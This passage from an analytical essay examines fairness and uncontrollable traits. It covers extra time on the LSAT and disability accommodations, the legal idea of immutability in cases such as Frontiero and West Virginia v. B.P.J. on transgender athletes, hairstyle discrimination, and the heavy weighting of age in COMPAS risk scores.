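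The argument about giving teachers something to act on also depends on whose control we mean. Baker and colleagues define demographic facts as those a school cannot feasibly or ethically change, rather than those a pupil cannot change. A child cannot control how well her school teaches maths, but the school and the state can. Poor teaching is therefore a good reason to send her school another maths teacher, but not to lower her grade. The Milwaukee student in The Markup similarly suggested that the state use its predictions to improve places like the schools on the city's north side.

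## Extra time in exams and decisions that must take disability into account

Wisconsin used facts that pupils could not control to decide who got help, but the help did not change how anyone marked their work, as help for a disability often does. Disability usually appears beside race and sex on lists of uncontrollable traits, but exam boards cannot protect it in the obvious way, by ignoring it. American and British law both require them to offer some disabled candidates an accommodation, which is a change to a test, job or rule that lets a disabled person take part on fair terms. The most common accommodation in exams is extra time.

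Arif Khan and colleagues describe formal equality of opportunity, the view that the best-qualified person should win. Computer scientists usually apply it as fairness through unawareness, which here means ignoring disability. But the view also requires a test to measure qualifications equally well in every group. These two requirements can conflict for a disabled candidate, because a test that ignores her disability may end up measuring it.

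### Two paths from a disability to a score

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is meant to measure reasoning, and it gives candidates 35 minutes for each section of about 26 questions. In a causal graph, a disability can affect the score by two paths, one through reasoning and one through a barrier such as slow reading. Extra time should remove only the effect of the barrier, so it is an attempt at path-specific fairness.

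Suppose three candidates reason equally well. Each gets 80% of the questions they reach right and leaves the rest blank.

| | Minutes per question | Right answers in 35 minutes | Right answers in 53 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, who has dyslexia | 2 | 14 | 21 |
| Tom, a quick reader | 1¼ | 21 | 21 |
| Owen, a slow reader with no diagnosis | 1¾ | 16 | 21 |

Under the usual limit, Nadia gets seven fewer right than Tom. Time and a half, or 53 minutes, removes the difference.

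Now suppose Ruth was once Tom's equal, but a head injury slowed her to two minutes a question and lowered her accuracy to 70%. She gets 12 right in 35 minutes and 18 in 53. Extra time restores six of the nine marks she lost to the injury. The other three reflect a real loss of reasoning, which no accommodation is supposed to make up for. Counterfactual fairness would restore all nine, since she lost them all because of the injury. If the case for extra time were simply that Ruth did not choose her injury, it would be hard to explain why she should get back only six.

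The path through speed is objectionable only if speed is not part of the skill being tested. A court interpreter has to keep up with the witness, so extra time would spoil a test of interpreting. *Extra time in assessments*, a review for Ofqual by Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025), gives the similar example of a calculator in an exam that tests whether students can calculate for themselves. Similarly, under American law, a school need not make an accommodation that would "fundamentally alter" its programme or impose an undue burden, as the James G. Martin Center explains.

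Law is a harder case than interpreting, because a lawyer has to think quickly when cross-examining a witness but can usually take another hour to draft a will. Henderson writes that testing specialists regard speed and reasoning as separate abilities with little or no correlation. He explores whether the LSAT predicts law school exam results partly because both reward speed. If so, the time limit could make the LSAT a better predictor without making it a better measure of reasoning.

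### What extra time does to scores

If a time limit holds disabled students back more than others, extra time should raise their scores more, an effect researchers call a differential boost. Cuff and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, 32 of them American, and most reported that extra time helped at least some students. Disabled students often gained more than non-disabled students, but in some studies both groups gained about equally, and in a few the non-disabled students gained more.

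In a 1997 experiment, 44 university students with learning disabilities and 44 without took algebra tests with a 12-minute limit and with no limit. Without the limit, the students with learning disabilities scored about as well as the others had in 12 minutes, and the others barely improved. The two groups were in much the same position as Nadia and Tom. In a 2007 experiment, 54 younger pupils, half of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), had 12 minutes for a maths test and then six more. Both groups improved, but the pupils without ADHD improved more. Cuff and colleagues point out that the time limits in this experiment were too tight for everyone, even with the extra minutes.

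The benefit of extra time also depends on the kind of question. In a study of 373 pupils, those with learning disabilities gained more than the others on maths problems that involved a lot of reading, but less on plain calculation. Some of them may not have known how to do the calculations, in which case more time would not have helped.

A larger gain from extra time for disabled students is good evidence that the time limit was a bigger barrier for them, but it does not show that giving the time only to them is fair. Nadia gains seven marks from extra time and Owen gains five, so a study of people like them would show a differential boost. But if only Nadia gets the time, she finishes five marks ahead of Owen, who reasons exactly as well as she does. Equal gains would not show that Nadia doesn't need extra time, because the limit might have been too short for everybody.

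Group averages also hide a lot of variation. In one study, the effect of extra time on individual pupils with learning disabilities ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* (2025) reports that extra time in maths tests helped pupils who already worked thoroughly, while others lost interest with or without it. A 2015 study found that students with more symptoms of ADHD benefited less. However, *Efficacy of Extended Time on Exams for College Students and Applicants*, a plan for a larger randomised trial, criticises the 2015 study for recruiting nobody diagnosed with ADHD and using a reading task of only ten minutes.

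Being allowed extra time may help even someone who does not use it, perhaps by making her less anxious. Suk and Park (2026), in *Causal Mediation and Functional Outcome Analysis with Process Data*, treat this as a direct effect, and the benefit of using the extra minutes as an indirect effect. They studied 4,130 American eighth-graders who were eligible for extra time in a national maths test because of a disability or limited English. Only about 30% of those given extra time used it. Pupils who had it available reached more questions, but neither effect on final scores was statistically significant. Pupils had little at stake in that test, so the result may not apply to the LSAT, where almost everyone has a reason to stay to the end.

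### The settlement over marked scores

Until 2014, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, flagged the scores of candidates who took the test with extra time. According to Blueprint Prep's *What California's Ruling on Accommodated LSATs Means*, LSAC told law schools to interpret such a score "with great sensitivity and flexibility" and did not report how the candidate ranked against others.

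California's civil rights agency sued LSAC in March 2012, and the federal Justice Department joined the case that October. According to the Justice Department's *Law School Admission Council Agrees to Systemic Reforms and $7.73 Million Payment*, the complaint alleged that LSAC routinely refused accommodations, even to people with permanent physical disabilities or records of accommodations going back to childhood. In May 2014, LSAC agreed to stop marking scores and to pay $7.73 million, partly to compensate people who had applied for accommodations. It also agreed to automatically grant most accommodations that a test taker had already received on an earlier admissions test, such as the SAT. LSAC did not admit liability, according to ABA Journal's *LSAC to pay $7.73M, change LSAT policies in settlement of ADA suit*.

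LSAC had some evidence for treating these scores differently. In *Predictive Validity of Accommodated LSAT Scores*, Thornton, Reese and Pashley (2002) used data on 590 entering classes at 168 law schools and found that scores earned with extra time tended to overpredict first-year grades. As an invented example, if students who scored 160 in the usual time averaged 3.2 in their first year, students who scored 160 with extra time might average only 3.0. Scores earned with other accommodations, such as large print, predicted grades about as well as scores earned without accommodations.

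A later LSAC study found the same pattern, according to its conclusions in lsat4life's forum post *LSAC Reports on Accommodated Test-taking*. This time LSAC also reported that college grades overpredicted the same students' results, though the drop in their class rank was clearer for the LSAT. If two different measures both overpredict, part of the reason may be what happens to these students at law school.

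The simplest explanation is that some candidates got more time than they needed. But law schools might also give disabled students less extra time than LSAC did, or a condition such as depression might hurt performance more over a year of study than in a one-morning test. Muller, in *Time Accommodations and the Predictive Value of LSAT Scores*, points out that the students with extra time are underperforming at law school, which is not what people who suspect an unfair advantage usually have in mind. He thinks the test may be poorly matched to law school. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what accommodations each student had in law school exams and how much time those exams allowed.

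Marking scores earned with extra time would help a law school choose between two applicants for its last place who both scored 168, one of them with extra time. If the school only wants the higher expected first-year grade, it should prefer the applicant who took the test in the usual time.

Dorf on Law's *The LSAC's Contempt for LSAT Takers with Disabilities* (2018) objects that the mark revealed applicants' disabilities against their will and implied that their scores were doubtful. In causal terms, the mark opened a direct path from disability to the admissions decision, because schools that would not otherwise have known about a disability could act on it. The mark was also crude, because a school that discounted every marked score would discount both Nadia's, which the extra time had made accurate, and that of someone who had received more time than he needed. If the school's own exams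 caused the low grades, the school would be rejecting applicants because of a barrier it could remove.

This strengthens the case against marking, but the evidence of overprediction is still a reason to review how LSAC sets its time limits. Cuff and colleagues suggest that exam boards should give everyone enough time, unless speed is part of what they want to measure. Any more time would then not help anyone much. Owen would get his 21 without needing a diagnosis, but the test would have to last longer or have fewer questions.

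### Who gets extra time now

LSAC approved 729 requests for accommodations in 2012–13, fewer than half of those it received, according to its *Accommodated Test-Taker Trends and Performance for the June 2012 Through February 2017*. In 2024–25 it approved 44,153, or about 99% of requests, according to Kelly and Morgan (2026) in *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns*. Not everyone who was approved took the test. Candidates took 27,660 tests with accommodations that year, nearly all with extra time. These made up roughly 16% of all LSATs, compared with under 5% in 2018–19.

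Psychological conditions, such as anxiety and depression, have overtaken ADHD as the most common grounds for accommodation requests. LSAC approved 1,822 requests in this category in 2018–19 and 24,420 in 2024–25. Some of the increase may come from students whose need for help went unrecognised before, but a system that approves 99% of requests is unlikely to turn away many people who merely want an advantage.

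The scores do not show which explanation matters more. Candidates with accommodations average four or five points more than the rest, on a scale from 120 to 180, but people organised enough to apply for an accommodation may also prepare more. Among people who took the test a second time, the most common gain was two points for those who had accommodations both times, and seven for those who had them only the second time. Kelly and Morgan warn that people in the last group may have scored too low the first time because they lacked the accommodations they needed.

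Between 2012 and 2017, white candidates were more likely than Black or Asian candidates to have accommodations. That difference has since almost disappeared. Between 2018 and 2025, 10% of white, 11% of Black and 9% of Asian candidates had accommodations. But it still exists for some diagnoses. White candidates received 58% of approvals for learning disorders, although they made up only about half of the candidates without accommodations. Black candidates made up about 11% of the candidates without accommodations and received 8% of approvals for learning disorders, but 18% of those for visual impairments.

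A diagnosis can also depend on where someone went to school. Researchers at Teachers College, Columbia University found that a pupil's school substantially affected whether she received extra time, even after allowing for differences between pupils. Gap Letter's *All I Want For Christmas Is… More Time On The Exam*, a newsletter critical of the trend, reports that 38% of students at Stanford and over 20% at Harvard qualify for disability accommodations. Neither Owen nor Nadia chose to read slowly, and Owen may lack a diagnosis only because nobody at his school suggested an assessment.

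### Medical and social accounts of disability

On the medical account, a disability is a condition of someone's body or mind. Nadia's dyslexia lowers her score, and the extra time compensates her for it. On the social account, which disabled activists in Britain developed in the 1970s, her slow reading is only an impairment, and her disability comes from the 35-minute limit LSAC chose, which suits other people.

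The medical account raises questions about a person's control over her condition, such as whether she caused it or could treat it, and these are often hard to answer. Reviewing Clarke's work on immutability for Jotwell, the legal scholar Elizabeth Weeks Leonard gives the example of obesity, which can result from body chemistry, or from living where healthy food is expensive and exercise is unsafe, though people tend to blame it on poor self-control. Under American law, courts can mostly avoid the question of treatment. Since 2008, they have had to disregard the benefits of medication when deciding whether a condition counts as a disability, so a student does not lose her legal protection if medication controls her symptoms.

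The social account focuses more on what the institution can control. LSAC cannot change how fast Nadia reads, but it can change the time limit, add breaks or print the questions in larger type. This explains why the law requires accommodations, since merely requiring examiners to ignore disability would leave the barrier in place. It also explains why the burden on the institution matters as well as the disadvantage to the student.

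But some of the disadvantage would remain in any surroundings. A candidate with a migraine is in pain no matter how long the test lasts, and another half hour may make the pain worse. The finding that students with more ADHD symptoms gained less from extra time may be another example, if the symptoms that slowed them down also stopped them from using the added minutes. Neither account seems enough by itself to decide what a particular student should get.

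### Why switching disability on and off is a poor test

An auditor might adapt the name-swap test by changing one entry from "disabled" to "not disabled". LSAC would fail this test, because the time it allows depends on that entry. An exam board that gave everyone 35 minutes would pass, and Nadia would lose her seven marks. The swap can detect an employer who throws away applications that mention a wheelchair, but not a failure to accommodate, where the complaint is that the employer treated everyone the same.

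Changing the disability itself, along with everything it causes, is no easier. A single disability variable groups a blind candidate, who may need the questions in Braille, with one who needs a rest break because of anxiety. Someone who lost her sight at 30 went to school sighted, so imagining her without the disability changes only the years since, whereas imagining the same for someone born blind means inventing a whole education. The symptoms of multiple sclerosis can come and go, so the same person may need no help in March and a great deal in May.

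The effect of dyslexia also depends on the surroundings. Nadia loses seven marks to it in a 35-minute section and none in a 53-minute one, so there is no fixed value that an auditor could look up. It would be more useful to ask whether she could show her reasoning under the conditions she was given, and what it would have taken to change them.

### What disabled pupils must prove

If treating everyone alike can be discrimination, many disabled people with a valid complaint will have no evidence that anyone meant them harm. This mattered in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in June 2025. A.J.T. is a teenager in Minnesota with a rare form of epilepsy. Frequent morning seizures kept her from attending school before noon, so her parents asked for evening lessons. The school district refused, so she got about four and a quarter hours of teaching a day, while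 other pupils got six and a half.

The appeals court covering Minnesota required pupils bringing such claims to show that the school had acted with "bad faith or gross misjudgment", a stricter standard than it applied to disabled people in other settings. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, SCOTUSblog's *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools, Independent School District No. 279* reports, and held that pupils need only meet the same standards as disabled people in other settings. A pupil who wants a court to order an accommodation therefore does not have to prove that the school intended to discriminate. To win damages, most courts require her to show "deliberate indifference", meaning roughly that the school knew her rights were probably at risk and failed to act.

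The justices sent A.J.T.'s case back to the lower court, so she did not win her claim outright. The district had also argued that the stricter standard should apply to all disability claims, not just those about education. According to LCW's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules ADA and Rehabilitation Act Claims Require the Same*, the Court declined to consider this argument because the district had raised it too late. Someone could raise it again in another case, and if it succeeded, disabled people would find it much harder to challenge a refusal that was merely thoughtless.

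### A deaf applicant and a video interview

Automated hiring tests raise the same problem. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies a platform for recorded video interviews. It represented a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for a human captioner because automatic captions are often inaccurate, and Intuit refused. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening".

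The complaint also alleges that the software was likely to score deaf and non-white speakers less accurately. Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI scoring for this interview. If HireVue is right, auditing the scoring software would reveal nothing about her case. She could still have a good complaint about the captions, because hearing applicants could follow the questions without them.

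## Sex in school sport and the legal idea of an immutable trait

Exam boards must consider some candidates' disabilities to test them fairly, and schools consider sex in sport for a similar reason. If a school had one basketball team open to everyone, boys would fill most of the places, so schools usually run a separate team for girls. Yet American courts are suspicious of laws that classify people by sex, partly because sex is an immutable characteristic, the legal term for a trait fixed by birth or otherwise beyond choice. On 30 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether states could keep transgender girls off girls' teams.

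### Lieutenant Frontiero's husband

Sharron Frontiero, a lieutenant in the U.S. Air Force, applied for a larger housing allowance and medical benefits for her husband, Joseph. A male officer got these for his wife automatically, but a female officer had to show that she provided more than half of her husband's support. Frontiero could not, because Joseph, a student, received $205 a month in veterans' benefits, which covered more than half of his living costs of about $354. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found the rule unconstitutional.

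Four of the eight justices wanted courts to be as suspicious of classification by sex as of classification by race. They called sex "an immutable characteristic determined solely by the accident of birth" and argued that legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility. They took that principle from a 1972 case about a dead worker's children, who had lost benefits because their parents were not married.

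The four justices whose opinion made immutability famous also gave other reasons. They described a long history of laws against women, who for much of the 19th century could not hold office or serve on juries. They also argued that sex deserved more protection than intelligence or physical disability, which people do not usually choose either, because sex often has no bearing on what a person can do.

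A lower court had upheld the rule about husbands because husbands were usually the breadwinners and about 99% of service members were men, so presuming that wives were dependent might save a lot of paperwork. The Supreme Court did not accept that this justified treating female officers worse.

The Court later adopted a test called intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law that classifies by sex to be "substantially related" to an important government objective. Laws that classify by race face a stricter test, and most other laws need only a rational basis. To decide whether another group should get extra protection, judges ask whether an obvious or immutable trait sets it apart, whether it has suffered discrimination, and whether it lacks political power.

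Clarke points out that the Court has never made immutability necessary or sufficient for special protection. It has protected foreign residents, although many can become citizens. It has refused special protection to older people and to people with intellectual disabilities, although they cannot change their age or condition.

### From accidents of birth to personal identity

In the 1980s and 1990s, most courts that considered laws disadvantaging gay people upheld them, partly because they considered homosexuality behaviour and therefore not immutable. In 1989 William Norris, a federal appeals judge, proposed a different test in the case of a soldier the army had refused to re-enlist because he was gay. Norris asked whether a trait was so central to someone's identity that the government should not penalise the person for keeping it. He argued that racial discrimination would not become acceptable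 if scientists found a cheap and painless way to change people's skin colour.

This is the third meaning of "uncontrollable" set out at the start, a trait too important for anyone to be asked to change. Connecticut's highest court used it in 2008 when ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. Courts that adopt it usually keep the older test as well, so a trait can qualify either because people cannot change it or because they should not have to.

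Norris's example is a good argument against requiring a protected trait to be unchangeable, but it does not show which changeable traits deserve protection. He wrote that nobody would seriously want courts to protect burglars as a group. Clarke replies that Norris's comparison with race persuades only readers who already think that being gay is as morally acceptable as being straight. That belief is then the main reason the comparison persuades them, whether or not sexual orientation is central to anyone's identity.

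### B.P.J. and the girls' track team

B.P.J., a transgender girl in West Virginia, has lived as a girl since about third grade. She took puberty blockers, which prevented male puberty, and later oestrogen. In 2021, when she was 11 and about to start middle school, the state banned students who were male at birth from girls' sports teams. She sued under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and under Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education. She was able to compete during the case, and won a state high-school championship in girls' shot put shortly before it ended.

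In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that West Virginia could exclude B. P. J. from girls' sports teams. They reached the same result for Lindsay Hecox, a transgender student in Idaho who had gone through male puberty before taking hormones.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote for the majority, called sex immutable only to establish what "sex" meant when Congress passed Title IX. He quoted *Frontiero* as evidence that people in the early 1970s used the word to mean biological sex. The earlier justices had called sex immutable to explain why governments should hesitate to classify people by it, but Kavanaugh used their words to help show that a state may sort athletes by sex.

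His main argument for allowing this was that sex is relevant to sport. Males are on average taller, stronger and faster, so girls who had to compete against them would lose places and medals and might get hurt. He cited the International Olympic Committee, which puts the male advantage at 10–12% in most running and swimming events and at more than 20% in most throwing and jumping events. Safety and fair competition are important aims, and a rule based on sex serves them in most cases. B.P.J. agreed with all of this and argued only that the state had no good reason to apply the rule to girls like her, who had never gone through male puberty.

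### Against judging each athlete

Kavanaugh answered that a law need not achieve its purpose in every case to pass intermediate scrutiny. If it failed for an especially large group, that might show that the law was poorly matched to its purpose, but a state need not make exceptions for every small group. He thought requiring such exceptions would amount to applying the stricter test used for race.

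Kavanaugh also pointed out that B.P.J. accepted the exclusion of boys who were no stronger or faster than most girls. Suppose two students were both male at birth and have the same build and speed, but only one identifies as a girl. On B.P.J.'s view, the school would have to admit that student to the girls' team but could turn the other away. Kavanaugh concluded that her claim depended partly on gender identity, not just on physical ability.

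He also thought judges would be bad at assessing individual athletes. They would have to work out how blockers and hormones had affected each student, then compare her heart, lungs, muscles and jumping ability with those of other students. He called such assessments arbitrary and intrusive. Because sport is mostly zero-sum, even one wrongly admitted athlete could deprive a particular girl of her place or medal.

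Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that the Title IX claim failed but thought the lower court should first find out whether B.P.J. actually had an advantage. She cited a 1979 case in which New York let unmarried mothers, but not unmarried fathers, veto the adoption of their children. The state argued that mothers were usually closer to their children, but the Court ruled for a father who had been as close to his children as their mother was, even though most unmarried fathers might not have been. She also cited the 1996 case that opened the Virginia Military Institute to women, in which the Court ruled for the minority of women who wanted its harsh training and could manage it.

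She added that West Virginia seemed to have managed individual decisions before. From 2016 to 2021, schools could let a transgender student play if they judged that competition would stay fair, and an opposing school could appeal. But when the legislature ended that policy, there was no record of any transgender student playing school sport in the state, so nobody knows how well the policy would have worked.

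The evidence on B.P.J.'s own case was disputed. Her expert, a hormone specialist, said that testosterone in the blood is the main known biological cause of the difference between men's and women's athletic performance. He compared girls treated as she was to women with XY chromosomes whose bodies cannot respond to testosterone and who have no known athletic advantage. The state's expert, a professor of exercise science, said that boys have some advantage even before puberty and that this advantage then grows. No court had decided which expert was right. The majority ruled that the state would win even if B.P.J.'s expert was.

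### The path through puberty

The dispute is clearer when described in terms of causal paths, though none of the justices put it that way. Sex affects athletic performance mostly through male puberty, and perhaps a little through differences that exist in childhood. Puberty blockers taken early enough block the first path. The question is whether a rule may still use a student's sex at birth when she has not gone through male puberty.

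Suppose that girls run 1,500 metres in 300 seconds on average and boys in 270. Suppose also that 27 seconds of the 30-second gap come from male puberty and 3 from earlier differences.

| Runner (invented figures) | Time | Time without any effect of being male | Advantage from being male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average girl | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Average boy | 270 | 300 | 30 |
| Slow boy | 300 | 330 | 30 |
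| Transgender girl who never had male puberty | 297 | 300 | 3 |

The slow boy and the average girl finish together, but without the effects of being male he would have finished 30 seconds behind her. Sotomayor gives much the same answer to Kavanaugh's question about weak boys. She says in a footnote that the state wants to remove only the athletic advantage that comes from sex, and that a short boy still has that advantage. On this view, the school may treat two equally fast students differently because only one of them went through male puberty, regardless of their gender identities.

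This is a good reply on behalf of B.P.J., but it is weaker for Hecox. Hormones taken after male puberty cannot undo all of its effects. Oestrogen, for example, does not make anyone much shorter. The reply also implies that a boy who had never gone through male puberty, perhaps because of a medical condition, should be eligible for the girls' team too. B.P.J. did not ask for that, so Kavanaugh was partly right that her claim involved identity.

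The experts disagreed about the 3 in the bottom row of the table. If it is zero, West Virginia excluded B.P.J. for an advantage she did not have, much as Ofqual gave Amira a lower grade because of other students' results. Ofqual could at least have let Amira sit an exam later, whereas a race cannot show how fast someone would have run if she had been born female. But a school could ask whether a student had gone through male puberty, without having to estimate that speed or measure anyone's lungs. That question is much simpler than those Kavanaugh listed, though the school would still have to check children's medical records and decide what to do about students who started treatment partway through puberty.

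Sotomayor and Neil Gorsuch, who had joined the majority, agreed on a separate causal question under Title IX. If B.P.J.'s sex at birth had been female, she could have played, so her sex was a cause of her exclusion. Both justices thought this did not settle whether the exclusion was unlawful discrimination, and concluded that it was not, because the rules under Title IX allow separate teams. This supports Kohler-Hausmann's argument that a causal finding cannot establish discrimination without some view of what is fair.

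### Whether transgender status is immutable

B.P.J. also argued that the law discriminated against her for being transgender. The majority replied that the law classified students by sex and that the state would win either way, so the justices did not need to decide how much protection transgender people should get. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) had avoided the same decision a year earlier in *United States v. Skrmetti*, which upheld a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to help them live as the other sex. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the majority held that the Tennessee law classified patients only by age and medical use, and so needed only a rational basis. Khalilzadeh (2026) calls that reading formalistic. *Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, criticizes the Court for giving little guidance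 on how the Constitution regards transgender people.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Clarence Thomas, wrote in *Skrmetti* that transgender people are not a group that courts should specially protect. She argued that no one can tell at birth whether a person is transgender, that the young people in the case had begun to feel distress about their sex at different ages, and that some people who transition later identify with their birth sex again. She also argued that the term covers many different identities, so the group has no clear boundary, and that protecting it would require courts to second-guess legislatures about medicine, toilets and sports teams.

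She would also require a history of discrimination by law, because the constitutional guarantee restricts governments, not private employers or landlords. The lawyers had mentioned past bans on cross-dressing and military service but had not argued the point fully, and she left it open.

Barrett's worry about unclear boundaries has some merit, since a court needs to know whom it is protecting. Her argument about change is weaker. Some people stop identifying as transgender, but that does not mean a particular person could decide to. Requiring a trait to be identifiable at birth would also exclude religion, which adults adopt and abandon. Barrett lists foreign nationality, which naturalisation can end, among the classifications that courts examine closely, although she calls it a special case because Congress controls immigration.

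Thomas went further in B.P.J.'s case, describing transgender people as people with gender dysphoria, or distress at a mismatch between one's sex and one's gender identity. Because psychiatrists treat dysphoria, he called it a "mutable mental state", unlike race, sex or national origin. But a treatable condition is not necessarily one that the patient controls. Doctors can treat depression, for example, but people can't simply decide to stop being depressed. B.P.J.'s treatment was also meant to relieve her distress by changing her body, not her gender identity.

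Thomas compared dysphoria to immigration status, citing *Plyler v. Doe*, a 1982 case about children living in Texas illegally. The Court said in that case that such a status is not strictly immutable. But it struck down the Texas law, which kept the children out of state schools, because they had little control over where their parents had taken them. By the same reasoning, a trait that can be changed in principle may still be beyond an 11-year-old's control.

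### Cornrows, locs and the length of a boy's hair

Judges agree that the law protects race and sex, but they have long limited that protection when they considered the trait at issue changeable. Clarke reports that employers could let women but not men wear long hair because courts did not regard hair length as immutable. In 1981 a federal judge in New York upheld American Airlines' ban on all-braided hairstyles against a Black employee who wore cornrows, reasoning that she could easily change her hair. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against a Black woman who had lost a job offer because she would not cut off her dreadlocks. The judges said that an employer may not discriminate by hair texture, which is immutable, but may discriminate by hairstyle.

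Many states have since passed laws, usually called CROWN Acts, that protect hairstyles associated with race. Texas's took effect in September 2023. Around the same time, Barbers Hill High School, near Houston, began disciplining Darryl George, a Black student who wore his locs pinned up on his head. The school said the locs would fall below his eyebrows and earlobes if he let them down, which its dress code did not allow for boys. He spent most of that school year in suspension or a disciplinary programme. In February 2024 a state judge ruled for the school because the Texas law protects locs but does not mention length. A legislator who had helped write the law testified that protecting such styles implied protecting their length.

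That August, a federal judge dismissed George's claims of racial discrimination, which relied on the connection between his hairstyle and his race. But the judge let him pursue a claim of sex discrimination because girls at the school could wear their hair long.

In each of these cases, the person could have cut or restyled their hair. The judges' focus on this drew attention away from why an airline or a school needed the rule. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor whom Clarke discusses, objects that courts treat a group's ability to conform as a reason that it should. He points out that anti-Semitic laws are no more legitimate than racist ones, even though Jews can usually hide their religion and Black people usually cannot hide their race.

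The newer version of immutability would help George if locs were central to his identity, but not a classmate who wore them only because they suited his hair, even though the rule would be just as unnecessary for the classmate.

### Weight, pregnancy and criminal records

Clarke tests both versions of immutability on three traits that employment law only partly protects, one of which is weight. In a national survey she cites, weight or height was the third most common ground of discrimination women reported. Under the older version, courts and legislators tend to say that fat people could lose weight, although the law protects people with heart disease, which also depends partly on how they live. The newer version helps little, because many people do not consider their weight an important part of who they are and would change it if they could. If courts protected weight as part of someone's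 personality, they would struggle to explain why they did not protect every other aspect of appearance.

Judges may regard pregnancy as a private choice whose burdens women should bear. A lawyer could answer that having children is central to a woman's identity, but Clarke thinks this would reinforce stereotypes about what women are for. That argument might also win only a right to be left alone, which wouldn't help a pregnant warehouse worker who needs her employer to give her lighter work.

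The two parts of the older version of immutability conflict when the trait is a criminal record. People usually cannot erase a conviction, but they did something to get it. The newer version could make things harder for people with records, because arguing that a record is central to who someone is would support employers' belief that he will offend again.

Clarke's underlying objection is that both versions examine the person who suffers discrimination, when courts should examine the employer's reasons and whether many employers share a bias that repeatedly excludes the same people. *Skrmetti's Mistake*, an article published by the Cato Institute, makes the more radical argument that courts already violate equal protection when they choose which groups to protect more than others.

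### What is left of immutability

Some people still defend the idea. The legal scholar Sharona Hoffman argues that immutability, in its older and newer senses together, is the common thread in American employment discrimination law and should guide decisions about which traits to add. Senator Carl Levin appealed to the idea in 2008, when he supported a ban on genetic discrimination because people are born with their DNA and have no choice about it. The idea is also appealing in the case of the unmarried couple's children, who had not caused their parents' situation and could not have changed it.

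I think the best defence of the law's focus on immutable traits is that people who cannot change a trait keep facing the same discrimination, as Black job applicants do, whereas a man rejected for his beard can shave. This repetition adds to the harm and gives courts a reason to examine rules based on such traits more closely, but it doesn't settle whether a particular rule should stand.

A trait does not have to be immutable for a ban on using it to be justified. Religion is the usual example, and pregnancy is another, since an employer who rejects pregnant women wrongs them even if they all chose to have a child. Immutability is also not enough to justify a ban, because sports teams may select for height and universities for talent. A defender of the immutability theory could reply that these traits are relevant to the decision, but the critic John Hart Ely observed that this leaves little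 of the theory. If relevance decides whether an institution may use an unchosen trait, we can ask about relevance directly.

If relevance were always enough to justify using sex, Frontiero would have lost. Fewer husbands than wives probably depended on their spouses, but the military could have asked every couple the same question. Sex is also associated with reoffending, and its use in sentencing is much more disputed than its use in sport. Girls' teams have a stronger justification because they exist to remove an advantage that comes from sex, and a school that ignored sex would leave girls with few places. Neither the other girls nor B.P.J. chose their sex, so lack of control could not have decided between them, but the evidence about puberty might have, at least in part.

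That evidence may still matter elsewhere. The Court did not decide whether schools may choose to let transgender girls play on girls' teams, and lower courts are now hearing cases about that. In the 23 states without a law like West Virginia's, someone may still have to decide how much advantage, if any, a student who never went through male puberty has.

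## Criminal risk scores that use age, sex and past arrests

Sex and age both help predict crime. Men commit more crimes than women on average, especially violent ones. Violent crime peaks at around age 21, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018). Many American judges receive scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Defendants cannot choose their age, sex or race. COMPAS, the best-known of these scores, relies heavily on age, has led to a court case over its treatment of sex, and does not list race among its inputs.

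### What COMPAS predicts

Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998 to help prison and probation departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of offending before trial, of committing any new crime, and of committing a violent one. A score describes how people with similar histories have behaved, so it does not give the chance that a particular defendant will reoffend.

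Equivant keeps the formula secret but has named the inputs to the violence score. They are the defendant's current age, their age when a court first found against them, and scales for past violence, breaking the terms of earlier supervision, and education and work.

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, used 4,020 violence scores from Broward County, Florida, to estimate how much of the variation between defendants' scores each kind of fact could explain.

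| Facts used to explain the violence score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 57% |
| Current charge, juvenile record, past arrests and past imprisonment | About 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of past arrests | 68% |
| All of the above | 72% |

Age explained a further 48% of the variation in the score when added after all the other factors, and no other factor added more than 5%. Some of this may come from inputs missing from the data, such as employment, since young people are less likely to have steady jobs. Age mattered less in the score for any new crime, where it explained 27% of the variation by itself.

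To show what this means for defendants, they imagine James and Carl. James is 18 and is charged with marijuana possession. He has a similar charge pending and has missed one court date. Carl is 40 and is charged with aggravated assault. He has served two years in prison and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The two men could easily get the same violence score.

Giving younger people higher risk scores may be reasonable as a prediction. A federal tool that does this still underestimates reoffending among younger people and overestimates it among older ones, according to Palo Alto University. Someone who cared only about accuracy might therefore want that tool to give age more weight.

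### Youth as a reason for leniency

Courts also treat youth as a reason to punish people less. For crimes committed before age 18, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out the death penalty in 2005 and mandatory life sentences without parole in 2012, partly because young people are less to blame for what they do. Many states extend some leniency to people in their early twenties.

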